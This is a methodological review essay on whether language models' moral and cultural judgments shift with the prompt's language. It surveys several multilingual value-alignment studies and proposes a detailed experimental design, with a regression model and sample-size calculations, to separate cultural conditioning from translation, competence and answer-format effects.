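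A model can match speakers of one language without that language affecting its answers. Suppose Danes rate divorce 8 out of 10 on average for how justifiable it is, and a model also answers 8 in Danish (all numbers here are invented). If it answers 8 in English and Arabic too, Danish had no effect. Another model might answer 8 in English and 6 in Arabic, when Egyptians average 3. Its Arabic answer is still far from theirs, but it is closer than its English answer, as the cultural explanation predicts.

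A model's Arabic scores can move towards Egyptians' scores for reasons other than Egyptian values. A model that misunderstands Arabic drifts towards the middle of the scale, which in this case is also towards the Egyptians. A better test would use an act that the model rates 3 in English and Egyptians rate 1.5. Egyptian values should then lower the Arabic score, while misunderstanding should raise it. The model and the people surveyed may also have read the same harsh translation, which would lower both scores.

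### Size and pattern

When researchers compare several societies, a model can get the differences wrong in two ways. It can make them too small or too large, or it can be wrong about which societies are stricter. Here are invented ratings of one act in four societies:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Society D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Model 1 | 4.25 | 4.75 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
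| Model 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 4 |

Model 1 has the right pattern, with a correlation of 1, but its differences are only a quarter of their real size. Model 2's differences are exactly as large as people's, but their pattern is unrelated to the real one, and the correlation is 0. A single number can combine size and pattern:

slope = correlation × (spread of the model's ratings / spread of people's ratings)

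The slope is how much the model's rating rises, on average, when people's rating rises by one point. It is 0.25 for Model 1 and 0 for Model 2, and would be 1 for a perfect model. A model whose answers start to vary more between societies has improved only if its slope has moved closer to 1.

### Everyday behaviour in 90 societies

In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling measured both the size and the pattern of cultural differences. They used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of ten situations, such as a party. The researchers asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in English,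 to estimate the average rating in each society. The test therefore measures how well a model estimates a society's ratings, and those estimates may differ from the judgments it would give a user.

All four models underestimated the differences between societies. The differences in their estimates were 43 to 49% as large as those in the survey, or 47 to 54% after a correction for chance variation in the survey. The estimates also matched the survey's pattern across societies poorly, with correlations averaging between 0.23 and 0.33.

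Within a single society, the models' ratings varied more across the scenarios than people's did, so the models weren't just avoiding extreme numbers. Those ratings also correlated with the survey at 0.83 or higher. They were a good guide to which behaviours people find more or less acceptable in general, but not to how that varies between societies.

The models did better on some behaviours than others. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Correlations were generally higher for behaviour that people considered vulgar, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest this may be because texts discuss cultural differences over such behaviour more openly. When the prompt named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's ratings were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. But these ratings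 were not especially close to Americans' survey answers.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. This probably doesn't explain the poor results, because GPT-5 did hardly any better when asked specifically about students.

### Asking about a society in its own language

Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test for 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the language of each society's survey:

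| Model | Size of differences, English | Size, local language | Slope, English | Slope, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.57 |

Every model followed the real differences between societies a little better in the local languages. But Claude's differences doubled in size while its slope rose by only about a third, so much of the added variation did not follow the real differences.

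Some of the difference between countries may come from the languages themselves. If Claude gives higher numbers in Turkish than in German, asking about each country in its own language will push the answers for Turkey and Germany apart, even if Claude has learned nothing more about either country. To check this, the researchers asked Claude about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages.

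When GPT-5.4 answered in English, the differences it gave between countries were 0.36 times their real size. When it answered about each country in that country's language, they were 0.75 times their real size. When it answered about all four countries in a single language, the figure averaged 0.36 across the four languages, so the whole increase came from using different languages for different countries.

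That could still reflect local knowledge, but then the slope should have risen clearly too. It rose from 0.21 to 0.36 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.48 to 0.53 for Gemini, hardly changed for Claude, and fell from 0.35 to 0.28 for GPT-5. No change was much larger than its standard error, so all of them could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 even did slightly better when it answered about all four countries in German (0.39) than when it used each country's own language, and Turkish text can't explain that.

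### Countries that share a language

People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so translation can't explain why their ratings differ. The Arabic prompts given to a model about the two countries also contain the same scenarios, with only the country's name changed. The model can reproduce the difference in ratings only if it has learned something about how the two societies differ.

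None of the four models reproduced the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia. Their slopes for it ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 in English and from −0.19 to 0.06 in Arabic. The models had one disadvantage in this comparison, since the survey in Saudi Arabia did not include kissing, the topic on which GPT-5 had done best. Even so, the result suggests that Arabic doesn't give the models access to detailed knowledge of each Arab society.

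When a prompt names no country, a shared language also limits how well any model can match its speakers. If Algerians rate an act 1 on average and Saudis rate it −1, a single Arabic answer must differ from at least one of those averages by one point or more, which is half the difference between the countries. At best, prompting in a shared language elicits a mixture of its speakers' values, and the countries whose people write the most text will probably dominate that mixture.

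*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) included Portuguese because Brazilians and Portuguese people differ in their values. A researcher can therefore check whether a model's answers in Portuguese resemble either country, a mixture of the two, or the United States.

If researchers ignore the fact that countries share languages, a model can also seem to erase differences between countries that its prompts never mentioned. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, how justifiable 13 acts were. They used the official wording of two international values surveys and named no country. They calculated each country's score by averaging over its survey languages, so Switzerland's was about 70% German, 25% French and 5% Italian.

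The model's answers varied between languages but matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the survey answers did. Part of this similarity comes from the method, which scores each country by the languages used in its survey. Every country surveyed only in Spanish, from Mexico to Chile, gets an identical score, and Spain gets nearly the same one. Kenya, where 86% of the questionnaires were in English, ends up close to the United States regardless of what the model has learned about Kenyans' views.

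The results by topic are more informative:

- On bribery, tax cheating, fare dodging and benefit fraud, the model condemned the acts in almost every language, more strongly than most people do.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers varied much less than people's.
- On political violence, people disapproved nearly everywhere, but the model's answers varied a lot.

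The last result is the opposite of what cultural conditioning predicts, since a language should make little difference to the model's answers where its speakers agree with everyone else. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the answers depend on how the model interprets "political violence", which could mean anything from a scuffle at a protest to a massacre. A small difference in translation could easily change that interpretation.

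On the second group of topics, the paper contradicts itself about whether the model is too restrictive or too permissive. One passage describes it as more restrictive than people outside the West, but another places its answers in the range typical of Western countries, which are more permissive. The researchers measured how badly the model matches people in many countries, but they didn't test whether using those people's language improves the match, for example, whether Hindi brought the model closer to Indians than English would have.

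### Whether better language skills help

The cultural explanation could still hold if these mismatches come from the models' poor language skills. In that case, models that are better at Danish should match Danes more closely, because a model that processes Danish text poorly is unlikely to pick up Danish values from it.

Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked the model to imagine surveying, for example, ten random people on a topic and to write down the responses, with the language as the only clue to where these people lived. They did not ask for the model's own opinion, because models tend to agree too readily. Another model labelled each response as for or against, and the researchers compared the share in favour with the share in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

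Google's Gemma models matched people better as the models' language skills improved, in all four languages. OpenAI's models showed this relationship only in English. The published version of the study added a third family, OLMo, whose results were also inconsistent. In the earlier version, a model's consistency when asked about the same topic again was a better predictor of how well it matched people than its language skills were.

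Those comparisons are weaker tests than they seem. Most pairs of countries in the survey correlate at between 0.7 and 0.95, because people in most places tend to favour the same things. A model could therefore match Danes fairly well without having learned anything specific to Denmark. A model can also perform well across languages and still have large gaps in its cultural knowledge, as *MSQA* (2026) found when it tested 21 leading models on 1,064 factual questions written in 11 language groups rather than translated.

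### The reasoning behind the verdicts

Farid and colleagues examined the reasons models give as well as their verdicts. They had Llama-3.3-70B score how much Qwen3.5-27B's explanations in six languages drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effects on everyone's wellbeing, led in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish, with 38% to 56% of the total. Deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules, led in Hindi with 38%. The theory that morality consists of God's commands never exceeded 3%, even in Arabic.

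The researchers concluded that the model reasons in much the same, largely Western way in most languages. But in many prompts, they told it which ethical theory to use. One Hindi prompt described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and a Chinese one explained deontology. The totals therefore depend partly on how many dilemmas came with each instruction.

Using a model as the judge adds uncertainty. One expert checked its scores on only 40 explanations, 20 in English and 20 in Hindi. The average error per theory was 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, the only language in which a different theory scored highest. The expert checked none of the explanations in the other four languages.

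Farid and colleagues also tested whether moral words in a dilemma predict the verdict. They machine-translated a list of English words scored by how strongly they suggest care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity. In English, Chinese and Russian, words about care and fairness correlated with more permissive verdicts. In Spanish, words about fairness correlated with stricter verdicts, and in Hindi, words about loyalty correlated strongly with permissive ones.

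These differences may come from the translated word lists. The Spanish *justo* means "fair" but also "exactly", so *justo ahora* ("right now") could be counted as a mention of fairness. When the researchers translated the lists back into English, the lists' average similarity to the original ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic. Native speakers checked only the doubtful words.

In a third test, the researchers checked whether speakers' moral values predicted the models' choices, using scores from a moral questionnaire filled in by the people who had judged the UniMoral dilemmas. Of 30 possible links (five moral concerns in six languages), only four were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. None of the four involved care, and none were in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

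This is weak evidence against the cultural explanation, because the test could hardly have supported it. The models had to choose between two actions and knew nothing about the people who had judged each dilemma. If three unusually caring people happened to judge a dilemma, that gives no reason to expect a model to choose the first action over the second. So even a model that judged exactly as Hindi speakers do might show no link.

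### Tracing answers to the training text

Farid and colleagues then looked for the source of one model's wording by searching the public training text of OLMo 2 for exact phrases from its replies. Only about 3% of the words or word pieces in its English replies matched, and the average for dilemmas in the other languages ranged from about 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. The search settings capped the density of matches at 5%, which may have kept these figures low.

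The matching documents were nearly always in the language of the reply, as expected, because a Hindi phrase can hardly appear word for word in an English document. For Chinese, Hindi and Russian, most also came from the corresponding part of the world. This regional match is more informative, although the researchers couldn't confidently tell where many of the Arabic and Spanish documents came from.

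The researchers concluded that similar moral reasoning can arise from different training text. But they observed the similar reasoning in Qwen and examined the training text of OLMo, which learned mostly from English. The low rate of copying isn't evidence against cultural conditioning either, because a model can learn from thousands of Hindi passages that parents deserve obedience without repeating a sentence from any of them.

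### How much people themselves differ

Some mismatches may arise because people who share a language disagree with each other. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) studied the morals that people draw from stories. They translated plot summaries of 14 novels, each from a country with a different language, into all the other languages. Three people wrote a moral for each story in each language. One moral of an Egyptian story was that the meaning of life comes from one's passions.

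The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were much more alike across languages than people's were, as measured by embedding similarity. GPT-4o used the word "justice" in its moral for one story in 12 of the 14 languages. The main prompts told the models to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Writing the prompts in the local language made GPT-4o's morals more alike and Gemini's less alike, but both still varied less than people's.

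However, most of the human variation was between individuals, not cultures. Two people's morals for the same story had an average similarity of about 0.42 if they used different languages and 0.43 if they used the same one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. A single model has no individual differences, so it would look too uniform even if it reproduced every cultural difference. A fairer comparison would measure how much people and models vary within one language, then check how much more they vary between languages.

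### Training text is not a sample of speakers

The mismatch with surveys also appeared in models that predate chatbots. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested three early models in 13 languages, each tied mainly to one country, such as Greek and Korean. They turned survey questions into sentences with a missing word and checked, for instance, whether a model gave "important" or "unimportant" a higher probability after "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is". The answers differed between languages, but none of the correlations with the surveys was significant. With only 13 countries, a correlation had to exceed about 0.55 to be significant.

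Arora and colleagues had expected a better match. They suggest that the text may not represent speakers' views, because a small, unrepresentative group edits Wikipedia and the wider web over-represents people with good internet access. People may also express different views online than in a survey, and state-controlled news can widen the gap between text and opinion.

The simple formula for cultural conditioning shows why this matters. In it, the gap between languages L and M is *w* × [*s*(L) − *s*(M)], where *s* is the share of disapproving passages and *w* is the model's reliance on text in the prompt language. Let *h* be the share of speakers who disapprove, and let *b* = *s* − *h* be the difference between the text and the speakers. The gap is then:

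*P*(L) − *P*(M) = *w* × [*h*(L) − *h*(M)] + *w* × [*b*(L) − *b*(M)]

Suppose 70% of Hindi speakers and 40% of English speakers disapprove of couples living together before marriage. Of the English text on the subject, 40% also expresses disapproval. Young people in cities write most of the Hindi text, and only 35% of it expresses disapproval. If *w* is 0.25, the first term makes the model 7.5 percentage points more disapproving in Hindi, and the second makes it 8.75 points less disapproving. The model is therefore 1.25 points less disapproving in Hindi than in English, even though its answers follow the Hindi text exactly as the formula describes.

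A mismatch with surveys is therefore strong evidence against the claim that a model asked in Hindi will answer as Hindi speakers would. It doesn't by itself refute the narrower claim that asking in Hindi brings out the values in Hindi text, since that text may not reflect what speakers believe. But if defenders of the narrower claim explained every mismatch this way, no result could count against it. They need to show that the model's answers follow the text. With a model whose training data is public, researchers could count how often Hindi and English passages approve of an act, then check whether the model's answers differ in the same direction.

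## Whether language and culture can be separated, and a study that would test all five explanations

Most experiments that compare the effect of the prompt's language with the effect of naming a country assume that a researcher can change the language of a question without changing the culture. A critic can object that this is impossible, because a language's vocabulary, polite forms and kinds of writing reflect some of its speakers' culture.

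Suppose an English dilemma is about someone who refuses to lend money to their brother. The ordinary Korean words for "my brother" all specify whether he is older or younger, so the translator has to choose, and a Korean reader may think that an older brother is owed more. The translator could write "a male sibling" instead, but that sounds like an official form, which might also affect the judgment. The verb endings also have to show how politely the narrator is addressing the reader.

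The critic can add that better translators wouldn't help. If the word for "brother" includes, for Korean readers, what a brother is owed, then no question in Korean can mean quite the same thing as the English one. Asking how much of the gap comes from language and how much from culture would then be like asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width. Imai (2015), reviewing psychological research on language, culture and thought, also stresses that language and culture interact in complex ways.

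The objection is harder to answer for models than for people. Ji, Zhang and Nisbett (2004), in *Is It Culture or Is It Language?*, found that bilingual Chinese people grouped objects more by relationship and less by category than European Americans did, whether they were tested in English or Chinese. Upbringing therefore mattered even with the language held constant. Language mattered too, because participants from mainland China and Taiwan relied more on relationships in Chinese than in English. But a model has no upbringing that researchers could hold constant while changing the language, because it learned both language and culture from text.

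An experiment can compare the effects of changes a researcher makes, such as rewording a dilemma, naming a country or asking for the reasoning in Arabic, without separating language from culture. If a model gives the same verdict whether the Korean text mentions an older or a younger brother, that choice of word didn't cause the difference between its verdicts in Korean and in other languages. The critic is still right that any remaining effect of Korean comes from a combination of words, tone and associations, so researchers shouldn't call it the effect of "language alone".

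### Culture lies on the path from language to answer

In a survey of people, culture can distort a comparison between languages because upbringing affects both the language people answer in and what they think:

language of the survey ← upbringing → judgment

Researchers therefore try to compare people with similar backgrounds. In an experiment on a model, the researcher chooses the language, so the model's ideas about a culture can't have influenced the choice. They come afterwards:

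prompt language → associated values, or a guess about the user → judgment

Controlling for culture here would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If someone rated how "Egyptian" each reply sounds and compared only replies with equal ratings, that would hide any Egyptian values the Arabic prompt had elicited. It could also create a false effect, since misreading the Arabic might make a model sound less Egyptian.

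What a researcher can do is fix something in the prompt. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving some participants information about a possible intermediate cause and withholding it from others. Applied to models, with *Y* as the share of acts condemned, this gives two quantities:

total effect = *Y*(Arabic, no country) − *Y*(English, no country)

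controlled direct effect = *Y*(Arabic, Egypt named) − *Y*(English, Egypt named)

If the total effect is −10 points and the controlled direct effect is −4, the design alone can't establish that the model's guess about the user caused the other 6. Acharya and colleagues make the same point about indirect effects in general. The gap would also shrink from 10 points to 4 if the model never guessed where anyone is from, and naming Egypt lowered its score by 8 points in English but only 2 in Arabic. Naming the United States as well provides a further check, because a guess about the user should matter less whichever country the prompt names.

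Naming Egypt also may not hold every cultural factor constant. The model could represent a cosmopolitan Egyptian when the prompt is in English and a more traditional one when it is in Arabic. Prompts alone can't show that Arabic training text caused a shift. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) notes that showing this requires access to the training data or experiments that vary it.

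### Building the study

A combined study could center on English and Arabic, with the United States, Egypt and Morocco as the named countries. Egyptians and Moroccans speak very different dialects but share a written standard, so people in both countries can judge the same text.

Half the dilemmas should come from American writers and half from Egyptian and Moroccan writers, with each half translated into the other language. Let *L* be the effect of reading Arabic instead of English, and *T* the effect of reading a translation instead of an original. The Arabic result minus the English result is *L* + *T* for the American dilemmas and *L* − *T* for the Egyptian and Moroccan ones. If these differences were −7 and −1 points, *L* would be −4 and *T* would be −3. This assumes that Arabic has the same effect on both sets, so they should cover similar topics in similar proportions.

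Each dilemma needs three wordings in each language, from different writers or translators. Where a language forces a choice, as Korean does between words for an older and a younger brother, the writers or translators should make different choices. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds that such variants must keep the task and the answer format constant, or they no longer measure the same thing.

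Anchor items describing terrible acts and harmless ones would show whether the model has a default answer. Comprehension questions asked in separate conversations would show which dilemmas it understood. The model should answer these questions in each reasoning language too, because writing in another language can make it less capable. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) varied the languages of the instructions, the content and the response separately. Requiring a response in Spanish or Chinese instead of English lowered the success rate by about 11 percentage points, while the language of the instructions made almost no difference.

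Every dilemma then appears in both languages, with no country named and with a user from each of the three countries. Whenever a prompt names a country, it should do so by stating where the user is from, because the wording affects the result. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 101 survey questions. With the local language alone, three of them gave answers slightly further from local people's than they did in English. Asking the models to predict how someone from the country would answer brought all four closer, and by more than stating the user's country did. The study should still state the user's country, because it is about the answers users get, and a prediction shows what information a model has about a country.

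Telling a model in English to answer as a native speaker of another language is also no substitute for asking it in that language. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) gave eight models 600 requests for advice about relationships, friends, family and work. Models told in English to answer as, for example, a native Korean speaker recommended confrontation more often and gentler alternatives less often than models that read and answered the question in Korean. The native-language requests were translated and included no persona, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

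The researcher varies the reasoning language separately, by adding a neutral sentence such as "Write your reasoning in Arabic", and keeps everything else in the input language. Some models won't follow this instruction, but the researcher should still group their replies by the requested language. Dropping those replies could leave two sets of dilemmas that are no longer comparable.

For the verdict, half the prompts should ask whether the act was wrong and half whether it was acceptable. Huang and colleagues used such pairs to separate a model's judgment from its tendency to favor "yes" or "no". With plain questions, every model they tested leaned towards "no" in every language. If a model condemns an act 70% of the time when asked "Was it wrong?" and 50% when asked "Was it acceptable?", its judgment score is the average, 60%, and the wording shifts the result by 10 points in either direction.

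The prompts should avoid negative questions such as "Wasn't it wrong?". Japanese speakers can answer "yes" to mean that it wasn't wrong, and models are inconsistent about this even in English. When Huang and colleagues interpreted "yes" and "no" by a fixed rule, their interpretation contradicted the rest of the model's sentence in 31.3% of replies to negative questions, compared with 3.3% for plain ones.

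Refusals count as a separate outcome from unreadable replies. Finally, about 50 people in each country should judge a random sample of the dilemmas in their own language. With 300 dilemmas, that comes to 45,000 judgments, and collecting them would probably be the most expensive part of the study.

### The regression

Each AI model needs its own regression, since models sometimes shift in opposite directions:

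*y* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*D* + *β*₂*R* + *β*₃*DR* + *β*₄*T* + *β*₅*O* + *β*₆*Q* + country + (country × *D*) + *u*ᵢ + *v*ᵢ*D* + *r*ᵢ*R* + *w* + *e*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *y* | 1 if the model condemns the act, 0 if it doesn't |
| *β*₀ | Starting level: an original English dilemma, English reasoning, no country, "Was it wrong?" |
| *β*₁*D* | Effect of input language (*D* = 1 for Arabic) |
| *β*₂*R* | Effect of reasoning language (*R* = 1 for Arabic) |
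| *β*₃*DR* | Extra effect when both are Arabic |
| *β*₄*T* | Effect of reading a translation (*T* = 1) |
| *β*₅*O* | Difference between dilemmas by Arab writers (*O* = 1) and American ones |
| *β*₆*Q* | Effect of asking "Was it acceptable?" (*Q* = 1) |
| country | Effect of each named country |
| country × *D* | How much naming it changes the input-language gap |
| *u*ᵢ | How much more or less often the model condemns dilemma *i* than the average one |
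| *v*ᵢ*D*, *r*ᵢ*R* | How far dilemma *i* departs from the average effect of Arabic input or reasoning |
| *w* | How far one particular wording departs from the others |
| *e* | Chance variation between replies |

The terms *u*ᵢ, *v*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ and *w* are random effects. The regression estimates how widely they vary, treating these dilemmas and wordings as a sample of those the researchers could have used. Multiplying a coefficient by 100 converts it to percentage points. Since *y* can only be 0 or 1, researchers should check the results with a logistic regression. A second regression, with *y* = 1 for a refusal, shows whether language changes how often the model refuses.

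The sum *β*₁ + *β*₂ + *β*₃ is the change in the share condemned when the whole prompt and the reasoning are switched to Arabic and no country is named. It is averaged over equal numbers of American and Arab dilemmas so that *T* cancels out. The combined term matters because two language effects may not simply add up. In *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026), replies to English prompts were about 224 words longer in English than in Norwegian. For Norwegian prompts, the published coefficients imply that replies were about 76 words longer in Norwegian than in English.

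That paper also warns that ignoring differences between questions overstates statistical significance. Leaving out *v*ᵢ and *r*ᵢ is the greater danger here. If using Arabic changes judgments a lot for a few dilemmas and not at all for the rest, thousands of replies about the same dilemmas will make the average effect look far more certain than it is. Li and colleagues' regression allowed for differences in severity between AI models, but not for differences between dilemmas. A study that pools several AI models should also let each model have its own language effect, as *DEPART* (2026) does for test scores across languages.

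A further regression brings in the human judgments:

shift in dilemma *i* = *a* + *b* × (share of Arabs who condemn it − share of Americans who condemn it) + error

A model that becomes equally lenient about everything has a negative *a* and a *b* of zero. Cultural conditioning predicts a positive *b*. A mistranslation that affected people and models alike could also make *b* positive, so the people should read one wording and the models the other two.

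### How many dilemmas the study needs

Suppose the study should have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 4 percentage points at the usual 5% significance level. With one reply per language, each verdict becomes harsher (+1), becomes milder (−1) or stays the same (0). If *f* is the flip rate and *d* the net shift, the number of dilemmas needed is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*f* − *d*²) / *d*²

If *d* = 0.04 and *f* = 0.18, *n* is about 875. That value of *f* is roughly the rate that Li and colleagues found on the Reddit disputes when one language changed.

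Testing each dilemma in several wordings reduces the number of dilemmas needed. If rewording a dilemma within one language flips 12% of verdicts, wording and chance account for 0.12 of the 0.178 variance in the formula. The remaining 0.058 or so arises because the effect of Arabic varies between dilemmas. Averaging over three wordings in each language cuts the 0.12 to 0.04 and lowers *n* to about 480. Even with unlimited wordings, the study would need about 290 dilemmas. Repeating the same wording helps less because it averages out chance but not the effect of wording.

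Testing whether naming Egypt changes the language gap by 4 points takes more dilemmas, because the study has to compare two gaps. If the gaps vary independently, the variance doubles and *n*, the number of dilemmas needed, rises to about 960. Allowing for refusals in a tenth of the comparisons raises *n* to roughly 1,100, with 550 from each side. Testing ten AI models at a correspondingly stricter significance level would require about 70% more dilemmas.

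With 1,100 dilemmas, two input languages, two reasoning languages, four country conditions, three wordings and two forms of the question, the study would collect 105,600 replies from each AI model. That is feasible, since Huang and colleagues collected about 138,000 per model.

### What each explanation predicts

These are the predictions if each explanation were the only one at work:

| Comparison | Cultural conditioning | Translation | Competence | Refusals and formats | Reasoning language |
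|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input changes to Arabic, reasoning stays English | Shift | Shift | Shift towards the default | Possible shift | No shift |
| Reasoning changes to Arabic, input stays English | Possible shift | No shift | Shift if reasoning gets worse | Little shift | Shift |
| Different wordings in each language | Gap stays | Gap depends on wording | More flips in the weaker language | Gap stays | Gap stays |
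| Arab dilemmas instead of American ones | Same direction | Gap can reverse | Towards the same default | Same direction | Same direction |
| Anchor items | Almost no gap | Gap only where wording is faulty | Terrible and harmless acts both move towards the default | Both move towards a favourite answer | Little gap |
| Only dilemmas the model understood | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap disappears | Gap stays | Gap stays |
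| Country named | Gap shrinks if language is a clue to the user | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays | Gap stays |
| "Acceptable?" instead of "wrong?" | Gap stays | Gap stays unless the question is mistranslated | Gap stays | Gap shrinks or reverses | Gap stays |
| Shift compared with human differences | Follows them | Follows them if people read the same faulty text | No consistent match | No consistent match | No consistent match |

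Either competence or answer habits may push every verdict on the anchor items towards "wrong". Reversing the question distinguishes them if the habit is a preference for "yes" or "no". A model that favours "no" will seem lenient when asked whether an act was wrong and strict when asked whether it was acceptable.

Cultural conditioning and translation are harder to separate, because all three translators may choose the same harsh word. Like comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia, comparing Egypt with Morocco rules out translation, but it tests only whether the model has learned how the two countries differ. A model could learn that without Arabic affecting its default judgment.

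The cultural conditioning and reasoning language explanations may both be true, because Arab values might enter a model's judgment only when it reasons in Arabic. In that case, *b* in the human comparison should be positive when the model reasons in Arabic and close to zero when it reasons in English. If reasoning in Arabic changes verdicts while *b* stays at zero, the language has some other effect, such as making the model more lenient overall.

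### What the existing studies contain

| Study | Dilemmas from two cultures, translated | Several wordings per language | Countries crossed with languages | Countries sharing a language | Separate reasoning language | Human answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Second translator as a check | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Farid and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
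| Huang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | No | English only |
| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Eriksson and colleagues | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Haslett and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Luther and Brown | No | No | Yes | No | No | Country scores |
| Asseri and Asseri | No | No | Yes | No | No | Country scores |
| Jeripity Venkata | No | No | Partly | English only | No | Yes |
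| Wedgwood and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Won and Hu | No | No | No | No | No | No |

None of these studies varies both the reasoning language and the named country, so it remains unclear whether reasoning in Chinese makes models more lenient because it suggests that the user is Chinese. None uses comprehension questions to choose which dilemmas to compare, although Huang and colleagues included clearly acceptable and clearly wrong acts that could serve as anchor items.

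Researchers could fill part of this gap without writing new dilemmas, because Li and colleagues have released their English and Chinese dilemmas and their code. They could add "I am from China" or "I am from the United States" to each prompt, replace the native-speaker instruction with a neutral one, and ask a few factual questions about each story. This study wouldn't compare countries that share a language or include a new human survey, but it would test whether the effect of Chinese reasoning remains when the prompt states where the user is from.
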